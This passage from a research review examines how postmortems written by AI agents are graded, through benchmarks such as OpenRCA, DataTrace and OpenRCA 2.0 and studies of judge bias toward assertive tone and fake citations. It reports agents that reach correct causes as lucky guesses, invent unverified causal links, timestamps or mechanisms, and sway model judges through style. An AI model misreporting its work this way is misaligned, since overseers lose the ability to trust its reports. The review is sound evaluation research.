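|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 32 versions and having another model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. As debaters became more persuasive, judges chose the correct answer more often. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and this advantage grew with their skill. Consultants, by contrast, benefited more from optimization when they argued for the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate.

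A lone postmortem resembles consultancy because the judge gets one account and nobody argues against it. The judge is in some ways worse off, since it usually can't question the author. But Khan and colleagues made their consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, while the author of a postmortem is normally trying to find the right one. The 54% therefore doesn't estimate how well judges do on postmortems, and it comes from models that are now old. The more relevant result is that greater persuasiveness helped the judges only when there was an opponent. Taking a majority vote of several judgments raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy.

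Even debate depended on evidence that software had checked. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Judges were more accurate when the models could only quote than when they could only argue. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an "alternative narrative" that the judge could not detect. Report B is such a narrative. The judges in the study also sometimes believed unverified quotations after the researchers had told them not to.

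*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation still influences readers when an opponent argues the other side. In the study, 369 people each read a debate between two models about who was guilty in a detective story. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the shift reflected presentation rather than accuracy. None of the four kinds of change had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary differences in presentation may matter less.

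The two studies are compatible because Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues gave an advantage to one. Both also suggest that hard evidence is valuable. Among Liu and colleagues' participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This is only a correlation, and the evidence may have been clearer in some stories than in others.

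### Paying for specifics in a rubric

Some judges reward specifics because their instructions require it. Slips, a system that detects network intrusions, has a rubric for grading models' analyses of security incidents. The judge gives six scores from 1 to 10, three for the analysis of the cause and three for the risk assessment.

One of the scores for the cause is "cause specificity". An analysis gets 1 to 3 points for a phrase like "possible malicious activity", which could apply to any incident. It gets 4 to 6 for naming a general class of attack and 7 to 9 for identifying the specific behaviour, such as a particular pattern of scanning. Only the description of a 10 mentions a supporting chain of evidence. An analysis that names a precise attack without evidence can therefore get 9 points, while an honest analyst who can't identify the attack may get 3.

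It would be unfair to judge the rubric by this scale alone, because its other scores give some protection against unearned assurance. A separate score for "evidence grounding" measures whether the analysis cites specific events, including network addresses, counts and timestamps. An analysis with no specific data gets at most 3 points there, so a bare assertion loses much of what it gained. A third score gives credit for weighing other explanations against the evidence, which Report B doesn't do. The risk scores include one for calibration, and a model that always rates the risk "High" scores badly on it.

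The protection is weaker against invented evidence, because a made-up timestamp looks like a citation. An analysis that contains one could gain points for both specificity and grounding unless the judge compares it with the recorded events. The rubric refers to a graph of these events but doesn't specify whether the judge receives it.

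## The view that reports should be graded on checked evidence

On this view, grading a report should include checking its timestamps against the recorded events, because a made-up timestamp can pass for a citation until someone checks it. A grader should score the root cause and the evidence for it separately, so that a good story can't compensate for missing evidence. Software should do as much of the checking as possible, because the quality of an agent's writing doesn't affect a program's count of how many relevant logs the agent opened.

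Separate scores and mechanical checks are safeguards that a grader can use independently. The Slips rubric has separate scores, but a model gives all of them. A report's style can't affect a mechanical check that covers only the root cause, but Report C would still pass that check.

### Grading only the answer

OpenRCA, for example, checks the root cause mechanically. Xu and colleagues collected 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. For each failure, they give a model a half-hour window and the telemetry, and ask for one or more of the root cause's component, time and reason. The model gets one point if everything it was asked for matches the label, and zero otherwise. The prompt lists every possible component and reason, so differences in wording can't affect the grade.

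This test is strict because a model that finds the right component but gives the wrong reason scores the same as one that gets everything wrong. In 2025, the best system solved 11.34% of the cases. LLM Stats, a benchmark results site, now lists a self-reported score of 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Reports A and C would each get the point on the constructed incident, because a grade for time, component and reason doesn't cover the steps in between.

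Such a grade also can't identify guesses. The telecom cases have only five possible reasons, so a model asked only for the reason would be right about a fifth of the time by picking at random. An agent can do better than chance by blaming whichever service looks worst. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), the faulty service has the most prominent symptoms in most cases in existing datasets, so simple correlation is enough to find it. An agent could do well on those cases without working out how the fault spread.

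Another option is to grade the repair. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth have agents read logs and edit the faulty source file, and then a program reruns the failing scenario from end to end. Three of the six models fixed all five incidents, and the other three fixed one each. This method tests repairs very well, but it doesn't verify the explanation. Report C's author could restore the pool to 100 connections, see latency fall and still blame the deadlock.

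### How DataTrace measures support

DataTrace adds a mechanical check on the investigation. It concerns data pipelines, which compute tables and dashboards from other tables. Kwok and colleagues represent each pipeline as a graph. The nodes are objects that an engineer could open, such as tables, logs, tests, incident reports and query plans (a database's plan for running a query). The edges are the dependencies between them, which software extracts from the database and its code. A typical case then goes as follows:

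1. A program injects one of 21 kinds of fault into a working pipeline, such as duplicated records or a date filter that is off by one.
2. The program reruns the pipeline and records the symptom. It keeps the case only if the symptom is reproducible and the cause can be reached from it.
3. From the graph and the record of the injection, software derives an accepted evidence path, which is a set of objects that connect the fault to the symptom.
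4. An agent receives the symptom, but not the fault or the path. It can take up to 22 steps with its tools, which record every object it opens.
5. The agent submits a root cause. Software compares this with the injected fault, and compares the opened objects with the path.

The second comparison gives the evidence recall:

$$\text{evidence recall} = \frac{\text{opened objects on the path}}{\text{objects on the path}}$$

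A correct answer with a recall below one half counts as a lucky guess.

In the outdated exchange-rate case, the accepted path is the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables. The solver that traced the dependencies covered all three, so its recall is 1. Kwok and colleagues give a recall of 1/3 to the solver that guessed from the dashboard figure and the build log. By their formula it should be 0, since neither the dashboard nor the build log is on the path they list, but the answer counts as a lucky guess with either value.

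An agent could get perfect recall by opening everything, so Kwok and colleagues also compute evidence precision, the share of opened objects that are on the path. But they identify lucky guesses by recall alone. Accepted paths in their core set of tasks have between two and seven objects, so an agent with 22 steps could cover many of them just by looking around.

The threshold of one half is also somewhat arbitrary. When the researchers varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, the relative difficulty of the kinds of fault stayed fairly stable. The number of lucky guesses is less stable, because a higher threshold can only add to it.

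### Correct answers without enough evidence

For their main comparison, Kwok and colleagues gave each model 64 tasks and ran every task twice. These are the results for the seven commercial models:

| Model | Correct | Correct, with at least half the path opened | Lucky guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
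| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| Average | 48% | 40% | 18% |

The seven models differ greatly in how often they find the cause, but much less in how often their correct answers lack support. Requiring evidence doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't help someone who only wants to know which model to buy. It is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because about one in seven of even the best model's correct answers lacked support.

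The seven models gave 431 correct answers, 75 of which were lucky guesses. All 75 were among the 326 answers to cases where the symptom was an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. In the other 105, a number was wrong but nothing reported an error.

The likely explanation is that error messages reveal the cause. In Kwok and colleagues' pilot, one kind of fault renamed a column, and the resulting error named the missing column. GPT-5 found the cause every time but opened only 37% of the path on average, and 92% of its attempts were lucky guesses. To test this explanation, the researchers hid the logs but left the precise symptom in the prompt, which hardly changed how often models found the cause. When they also made the symptom generic, both correct answers and lucky guesses became less common.

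"Lucky" seems too harsh for some of these answers. An error that names the missing column is good evidence about what went wrong, whether or not the message is on the accepted path. But the agent didn't trace the route from the fault to the symptom. A postmortem that only quoted the error would be short and honest, while one that also described how the damage spread from table to table would include links the agent had never examined, as in Report C. DataTrace can't distinguish between the two because it doesn't grade what the agent writes about the route.

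The 105 cases without an error message include only correct diagnoses, so they don't show that models are reliable when there is no message. An agent without a message to rely on may have to follow the dependencies to find the cause. The agents that failed to do this gave wrong answers, which can't count as lucky guesses.

### Paths rebuilt from a known fault

To grade the route itself, researchers need to know what it was. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reconstruct it in *OpenRCA 2.0* for 500 cases with injected faults. They use forward verification, starting from the known fault and reasoning from cause to effect.

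The direction of reasoning matters because an engineer who starts from slow checkout requests can tell a believable story about many possible causes, including a slow database, a slow payments service and an overloaded processor. If the engineer starts from the smaller connection pool, they can predict that requests will have to wait for connections, then check whether waits rose at 14:03 and whether latency rose after that. A deadlock wouldn't be included in the reference path unless the telemetry showed one.

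The 11 models that Fang and colleagues tested named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom along a verified path in only 61.5%. So they gave no verified path in about a fifth of the cases where they found a faulty service. This is close to DataTrace's 18%, although the benchmarks use different systems and different definitions of support. The models identified the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases.

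*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026) is a public set of 500 such cases from demonstration applications for train tickets, hotel reservations and online shopping. Some cases have two faulty services. Each case includes the injection record, telemetry from before and during the fault, and a graph of the services the fault affected. The longest path in each graph has 3.5 services on average and nine at most.

The curators removed every case whose graph contained a cycle, and *ops-lite*, a similar dataset, also excludes such cases. Graphs without cycles are easier to score, but this rules out incidents in which a failure makes itself worse, for example when an overloaded service makes its callers retry and the retries add to the overload. Report B's account is of this general kind. Testing a grader only on failures that spread in one direction leaves out some of the outages that most need explaining.

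### Right causes with wrong links

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,000 attempts by AI agents to diagnose injected faults in a train-ticket application. The researchers ran nine agent frameworks (the software that lets a model use tools and plan an investigation) on 500 cases with the same Qwen model, and ran one of the frameworks again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the end of each attempt, the agent named a root cause and reported a graph of how the failure had spread. It could include links in the graph that it had not verified with a query, just as a postmortem's author can include a link without checking it.

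Lu and colleagues compared these graphs with reference graphs that they had built from the injection records, the telemetry and a map of the application. They scored the links with a standard measure called F1:

$$\text{link F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct links}}{\text{reported links} + \text{reference links}}$$

Suppose the reference for the constructed incident has two links, from the smaller pool to the waits and from the waits to the slow checkout. Report A has both and scores 1. Report C has four links, from the pool to a shortage of connections, then to the deadlock, the standby and the slow checkout. If we count its first link as correct, Report C scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 2), or 0.33.

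These are some of Lu and colleagues' results:

| Framework and model | Found the cause | Link F1 when the cause was right | Link F1 when the cause was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Agents that found the cause also got more of the links right, so a correct cause is some evidence of a correct explanation. But no combination of agent and model had an average link score above 0.67, even on the cases it solved. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai raised the share of causes found by almost 11 percentage points but barely changed the link score for solved cases. This comparison is slightly unfair to Claude, because the additional cases it solved may have been harder to explain.

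An F1 score also combines missed links and false links into one number. If the reference has two links, a cautious agent that reports one correct link and nothing else scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. An agent that reports both correct links and makes up two more scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), which is also 0.67. A benchmark for invented explanations should report separately how many true links an agent missed and how many false ones it added.

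Two of the researchers reviewed all 154 wrong answers from ThinkDepth.ai to find out why diagnoses failed. In 54.0% of Claude's failures and 68.3% of Qwen's, the agent claimed that one service had affected another without examining the requests between them. Far fewer failures (4.0% and 8.7%) involved not checking that the supposed cause came before the symptom. The researchers coded only wrong answers, so we don't know how often agents that found the cause also relied on untested links.

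Lu and colleagues then built a prototype, DiagGuard, that helps agents ground their claims in evidence and verify them. On two other benchmarks, it reduced these failures and raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the setup. This is encouraging for the view because it suggests that documenting evidence need not distract agents from finding the cause. Longer investigation alone doesn't seem to help, since among agents that worked step by step, failed attempts were longer than successful ones.

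### From opened files to written claims

Grading an agent on which files it opened can give it credit for evidence it did not use or understand. In DataTrace, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average evidence recall of 84%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found the cause less than a third as often. In Lu and colleagues' study, the ThinkDepth.ai agent misinterpreted telemetry it had retrieved in 86.0% of its failures with Claude and 61.5% of those with Qwen, for example by confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it.

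One could test whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence by hiding it and seeing if the answer changes. Kwok and colleagues have tried this only in a small pilot.

A good investigation can also score low on recall, because DataTrace accepts only one path per task. The researchers found that in 7 of their 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from symptom to cause could fall below the threshold. In the constructed incident, an engineer could open almost no files, restore the old pool size, see latency return to 200 ms and have excellent evidence for the cause. A grader that only counted opened files would classify this as a lucky guess.

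Real outages are also a problem because they have no injection record from which software could derive a path. Xu and colleagues used failures from real systems for OpenRCA, and had three engineers check by hand that each labelled cause could be identified from the telemetry. They removed 77 of 412 failures because the cause wasn't identifiable, the telemetry was missing, or the label didn't match the telemetry. Many real postmortems are presumably about incidents like those 77.

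None of these checks scores prose, which is their biggest limitation for grading postmortems. The agents submit component names, repairs or graphs, which software can compare with a reference. The checkpoints in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) come closer to checking what a report claims. The benchmark's RCA100 dataset has 103 injected faults and 661 checkpoints, each tied to a step in the causal chain. Almost all of the checkpoints specify a numeric condition that the agent must match, such as a level of latency or a number of errors, so mentioning the right metric is not enough.

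A similar checkpoint for the constructed incident might require a report to state that checkout latency was about 4 s after 14:04. A vague postmortem would fail it, but Reports A, B and C would all pass. A checkpoint for the rise in waits at 14:03 would favour Report A, because B and C omit it. But a list of required facts only penalizes omissions. If Report C's author added a sentence about the waits, the report would pass both checkpoints while still claiming a deadlock.

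To catch the deadlock, a grader has to start from the report and look for evidence of each claim. Some of this is easy to automate, such as searching the database log for a deadlock at 14:02:41. But for free text, another language model will probably first have to divide the postmortem into claims and decide which telemetry could confirm each one. This would reintroduce a model judge, although with a narrower task. Style has much less room to influence the answer to "Does this log record a deadlock at 14:02:41?" than the answer to "How good is this postmortem?"

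The mechanical checks also do not measure how much certainty an agent expresses. The "probably" in Report A does not affect its link F1 score, and Report C would score the same if its author had written that the shortage "may have" caused a deadlock. Grading this way neither encourages nor discourages hedging when the evidence is thin.

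## How much confident wording and cited authority move a verdict

A judge that reads prose can react to the word "probably", while a program that compares graphs cannot. If the judge reacts strongly, a writer can gain points by deleting a hedge or adding a citation. The dispute about style matters much less if the reaction is weak. Researchers have tested this by keeping an answer's facts fixed and changing how certain it sounds or which authorities it cites.

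### Hedged, plain and assured answers

The most detailed test of hedging is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Its first part has 2,000 answers by chatbots to factual questions. GPT-4o wrote an assured version of each answer, with a phrase such as "I am confident that", and a hedged version, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Five judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and decided whether it was correct. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that they accepted:

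| Judge | Plain | Assured | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o accepted correct answers 19 percentage points less often when they were hedged, even though it could compare them with the reference. But GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more when they were hedged, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points on correct answers from another chatbot.

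GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they contained a hedge (88.6%, up from 82.1%), so hedging made it stricter in general. But because 844 of GPT-4's 1,000 answers were correct, the extra strictness lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from about 91% to 76%.

In the second part, the judges had no reference. They chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 823 instructions, and saw every pair in both orders. The last two columns show how often two of the judges chose the correct answer:

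| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Plain | Assured | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Assured | Hedged | 94.8% | 89.4% |
| Hedged | Assured | 90.3% | 52.2% |
| Hedged | Plain | 88.3% | 46.8% |

Adding a phrase like "with a high degree of certainty" to a wrong answer made both judges slightly less likely to choose it. They chose wrong answers more often when the correct answer contained a hedge. The advantage of sounding sure therefore seems to come from leaving out hedges. In EMBER's terms, Reports B and C are plain and Report A is hedged.

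GPT-4o's losses in these pairs are small, but one answer in each pair was clearly wrong. The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither could be correct. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. Wording may matter more when correctness doesn't settle the comparison, although the two experiments differ in other ways too.

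Hedges hardly affected people's judgments. Nine people each judged 100 answers from the first part, with three people assigned to each version. They were 87.3% accurate on both plain and assured answers, and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against the argument that a model judge's dislike of hedges is acceptable because judges mostly agree with people.

A better defence is that hedges are informative if writers use them more often when they are wrong. This doesn't apply to EMBER, which added hedges to correct and incorrect answers alike. In the first part, GPT-4o also had the reference answer, so it didn't need to rely on tone.

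Newer judges do well on a harsher version of this test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and had a Llama model make each false answer assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and each correct answer tentative ("It is possible that..."). Over 500 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Even if the wording caused every error, it changed fewer than 8% of any judge's verdicts. However, these judges probably knew most of the answers, since TruthfulQA is public and dates from 2022.

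### Tone when the facts are equal

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether tone affects a judge's choice when the facts give it no reason to prefer either text. They had a model write two summaries of the same document with the same content, then rewrote one to sound more assertive without changing its facts. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters read the document and both summaries, then chose one summary or declared a tie.

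The researchers compared three judging procedures:

- **Direct verdict:** the judge picks a summary and briefly explains why.
- **Criteria first:** the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then picks.
- **Locked evidence:** the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. It can't edit these notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the scores determine the ranking.

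Their anchoring measure is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes toward the assertive summary:

$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\text{gain of the assertive summary}}{\text{gain of the assertive summary} + \text{gain of the other summary} + \text{gain in ties}}$$

An outcome that becomes less common counts as a gain of zero. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, calls 80 of them ties, and picks each side 10 times. After someone makes the first summary in each pair more assertive, it picks the first 19 times and the second 11 times, and calls 70 ties. The assertive side gained 9 verdicts and the other side gained 1, so anchoring is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. That sounds like an overwhelming effect, but only 9 verdicts in 100 moved toward the assertive summary. Tapwal and colleagues therefore also report the size of the movement:

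| Procedure | Anchoring | Verdicts gained by the assertive summary, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 |
| Criteria first | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 |
| Locked evidence | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 |

The second column of results is the better guide to how much tone matters. The effect is modest under direct judging, somewhat larger with criteria, and almost zero with locked evidence.

Criteria made things worse, which is surprising because a rubric is the usual remedy for impressionistic grading. The researchers suggest that judges reward an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency. They did not test this by removing the fluency criterion, but a rubric could well give a judge more places to reward style.

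Locked evidence might work partly by making judges more likely to declare ties. On unaltered pairs with equal content, judges declared a tie 82% to 94% of the time under this procedure, and almost never under direct judging. Ties are the right answer for such pairs, but a judge that tends to declare them might also miss real differences. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because judges that considered criteria first also declared ties on 71% to 84% of these pairs, and tone still affected their verdicts. The study reports no confidence intervals, and its judges are much weaker than the best current models.

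### Fake citations and the CALM tests

Authority bias is a judge's tendency to credit a claim because it cites a source or expert. The best-known test of it is part of CALM, the set of twelve bias tests in *Justice or Prejudice?*. A judge first compares two answers to a question. A model then adds an invented citation to one of them, and the judge compares them again. The citation is a book with an author and page number, a web address, or a quotation from a famous person. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that invented citations could make judges less accurate.

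CALM measures the effect with a robustness rate:

$$\text{robustness rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that stay the same after the change}}{\text{all verdicts}}$$

A judge that picks the same answer in 80 of 100 pairs has a robustness rate of 0.8. CALM also reports a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that survive a simple repetition of the prompt. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives a rough estimate of what the citation itself did:

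| Judge | Verdicts changed with a citation | Verdicts changed on repetition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 points |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 points |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 point |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 points |

Nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's verdict changes could be noise, although without the repetition it would look about as susceptible as Claude 3.5. The estimates are rough because the citation test used 150 pairs and the repetition used 439.

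Web addresses influenced all six judges less than books and quotations did. It is unclear how much of this influence came from the cited authority, because Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the citations in CALM's released data belonged to other questions. An answer about arithmetic might cite a book on an unrelated subject, and a judge could change its verdict because the citation was strange.

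### The same test on judges from 2026

Lukassen and colleagues had new citations written for each answer and reran the test on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They also changed the design by putting each citation on the worse answer and then on the better one. In CALM's example, the citation goes on the worse answer, where a judge biased toward citations will make mistakes but one biased against them will look robust, or even unusually accurate.

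They did the same with length and with emotional tone, for which they used CALM's cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites. The table shows how often judges chose the better answer. The 2026 rows give the median of the five judges.

| Change | Judge | No change | Worse answer changed | Better answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Fake citation | GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
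| Fake citation | 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 38% |
| Emotional tone | 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding | GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Padding | 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards fake citations, as CALM's account of authority bias would predict. GPT-4o penalizes them, and the 2026 judges penalize them so severely that they choose the worse answer more than two-thirds of the time when the better one has a fake citation. Judges also go from rewarding padding to penalizing it, but the effect is smaller.

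This should reassure anyone who worries that a current judge will be fooled by an invented reference. It is less reassuring for a writer who adds a citation to a good answer, although the judges may be right to penalize the citations in this test. They are all fake, and some are absurd. One answer to a question about the stages of a bird's life supports "The bird leaves its nest" with a made-up quotation from Nelson Mandela. Fabricating a quotation is a serious fault, and the judges' instructions list accuracy among the criteria. But a judge that marks down any citation would produce the same result. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations can distinguish between these explanations.

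Emotional tone has an even larger effect. One angry rewrite of a correct answer to an arithmetic problem begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer became angry, the typical 2026 judge kept its original verdict only 20% of the time, compared with 56% when it became cheerful. This fits Feuer and colleagues' finding that a sarcastic rewrite ruined a model's score. Some of the penalty is probably fair. Both answers in these pairs are correct and differ mainly in clarity, which an outburst can reduce, and most people would find the angry answer less helpful. Still, judges seem to prefer a calm, impersonal and definite style, the style of most postmortems, to a dramatic one.

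The researchers also tested appeals to authority that don't involve sources. Adding a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer raised that answer's share of verdicts by 17 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 7 with the median 2026 judge. Labelling the worse answer as a famous recent model's and the better one as an old model's had almost no effect on most judges, but raised the worse answer's share by 10 points with Claude Haiku 5.5.

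### Changed verdicts and wrong verdicts

A changed verdict can be an improvement, but a robustness rate doesn't show whether it is, because it counts changes without showing which answer gained. With a fake citation on the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 13 verdicts per 100 beyond chance and the median 2026 judge changed 12. Although these rates are similar, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, while the median for the 2026 judges rose by 22.

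The 2026 judges were more accurate when the citation was on the worse answer, but this isn't a sign of good judgment. They tended to choose against the answer with the citation, and when that was the better answer, the same tendency lowered their accuracy by 36 points.

There is also some doubt about which answer is better. The citation test uses pairs from model-training datasets and treats the answer labeled as preferred as the better one. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected answers may be just as good. A judge that switches sides on such a pair is inconsistent but hasn't made a mistake.

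Conversely, an unchanged verdict can hide an effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested citations, emotional tone, answer order and claimed majorities on models that return a probability for each answer. On about a fifth of the prompts, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. This matters whenever someone uses the probability itself as a score or a training reward.

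Most of the changes tested flipped mainly close calls. Verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped 30% of the time, and those above 0.9 only 3% of the time. Emotional tone and a citation on the better answer were exceptions that overturned even confident verdicts.

### What an average over tests conceals

Across the twelve tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed an average of 14.0 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, GPT-4o changed 8.7 and the median 2026 judge changed 9.7. (In one test the verdict should change, so the figure for that test counts verdicts that stayed the same.) These averages suggest that judges improved between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o but have not improved since.

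The individual tests tell us more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst results were for the order of the answers (37 per 100) and for overlooking broken reasoning (35). For the 2026 judges, these figures are at most 6 and 10. They have got much better at ignoring where an answer appears and at noticing nonsense, which are real improvements. But they react more strongly to how an answer is written:

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median 2026 judge | GPT-6.1 Sol |
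|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| **All twelve tests** | **14.0** | **8.7** | **9.7** | **11.3** |

The average across the five tests in this table is about 12 for both 2024 judges, about 18 for the median 2026 judge and 24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer judges are therefore more sensitive to presentation. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall average of 11.3 looks moderate only because it includes several tests that barely affect it, such as claimed majorities and notes about an assistant's identity. For choosing a postmortem judge, the tests that resemble postmortems are a better guide than the overall average.

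### Conflicting results on citations

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that cited authority still misleads recent judges. In a second set of 500 TruthfulQA pairs, their Llama model added fabricated citations, references to institutions and scholarly jargon to the false answer and left the correct answer plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to guessing. The same judges had chosen correctly at least 92% of the time when the false answers were only assertive.

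This appears to contradict Lukassen and colleagues (2026), whose judges became better at rejecting a worse answer once it had a fake citation. The results may differ because the citations were added differently. Lukassen and colleagues put a reference in brackets after an otherwise unchanged answer, where it is easy to notice and dismiss. Yin and colleagues' false answers use phrases like "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT", so the authority is part of the explanation. Such an answer may also look more informative, which several kinds of judges reward.

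The studies also use different judges and questions. The wrong answers in the other study are only less preferred, while those in Yin and colleagues' pairs are false. Their accuracy figures also include any pairs the judges would have got wrong without the citations. Until someone runs both designs on the same judges, the most plausible reading is that current models discount a conspicuous citation but are still vulnerable to authority worked into the text.

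### Warnings and second thoughts

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training: warning the judge in advance about a particular bias, and having it criticize its own verdict for signs of that bias and then decide again. They compared both with a separate model that other researchers had trained to detect biased verdicts.

| Test and judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-criticism | External critic |
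|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured tone, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Assured tone, gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Assured tone, Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Cited authority, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Cited authority, gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Cited authority, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

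A warning is easy to add and helped a great deal against cited authority. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while self-criticism corrected only 28. When Claude reviewed its verdict, it typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still declared the verdict unbiased because the false answer was relevant to the question.

Self-criticism also worked less well on citations when the prompt didn't name the bias. Claude reached only 80.8% when asked whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, but with a list of seven possible biases, it did as well as when the prompt named the right one. A list is more practical for real grading because nobody knows in advance which bias will matter.

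These gains are hard to interpret because the answer with citations was false in every pair. A judge that always rejected that answer would score 100% without assessing any claims. The tone test has the same flaw, since the assertive answer was always false. Yin and colleagues report that self-criticism did not turn correct verdicts on citations into incorrect ones, but none of their pairs included a correct answer with citations, so they could not test whether self-criticism makes judges wrongly reject such answers.

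Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that warning judges about fake citations could cause a serious problem. Their judges received no warning, but still judged good answers less favorably when they contained fake citations. A warning might make judges even harsher and lead them to penalize a writer who cites a real log entry. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the test with real and fake citations on both correct and incorrect answers.

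## Whether invented timestamps and mechanisms raise a postmortem's score

No published experiment seems to have measured whether invented timestamps and mechanisms raise a model judge's score for a postmortem. The results on tone and citations come mostly from studies using general questions, and researchers who work on incidents often avoid model judges.

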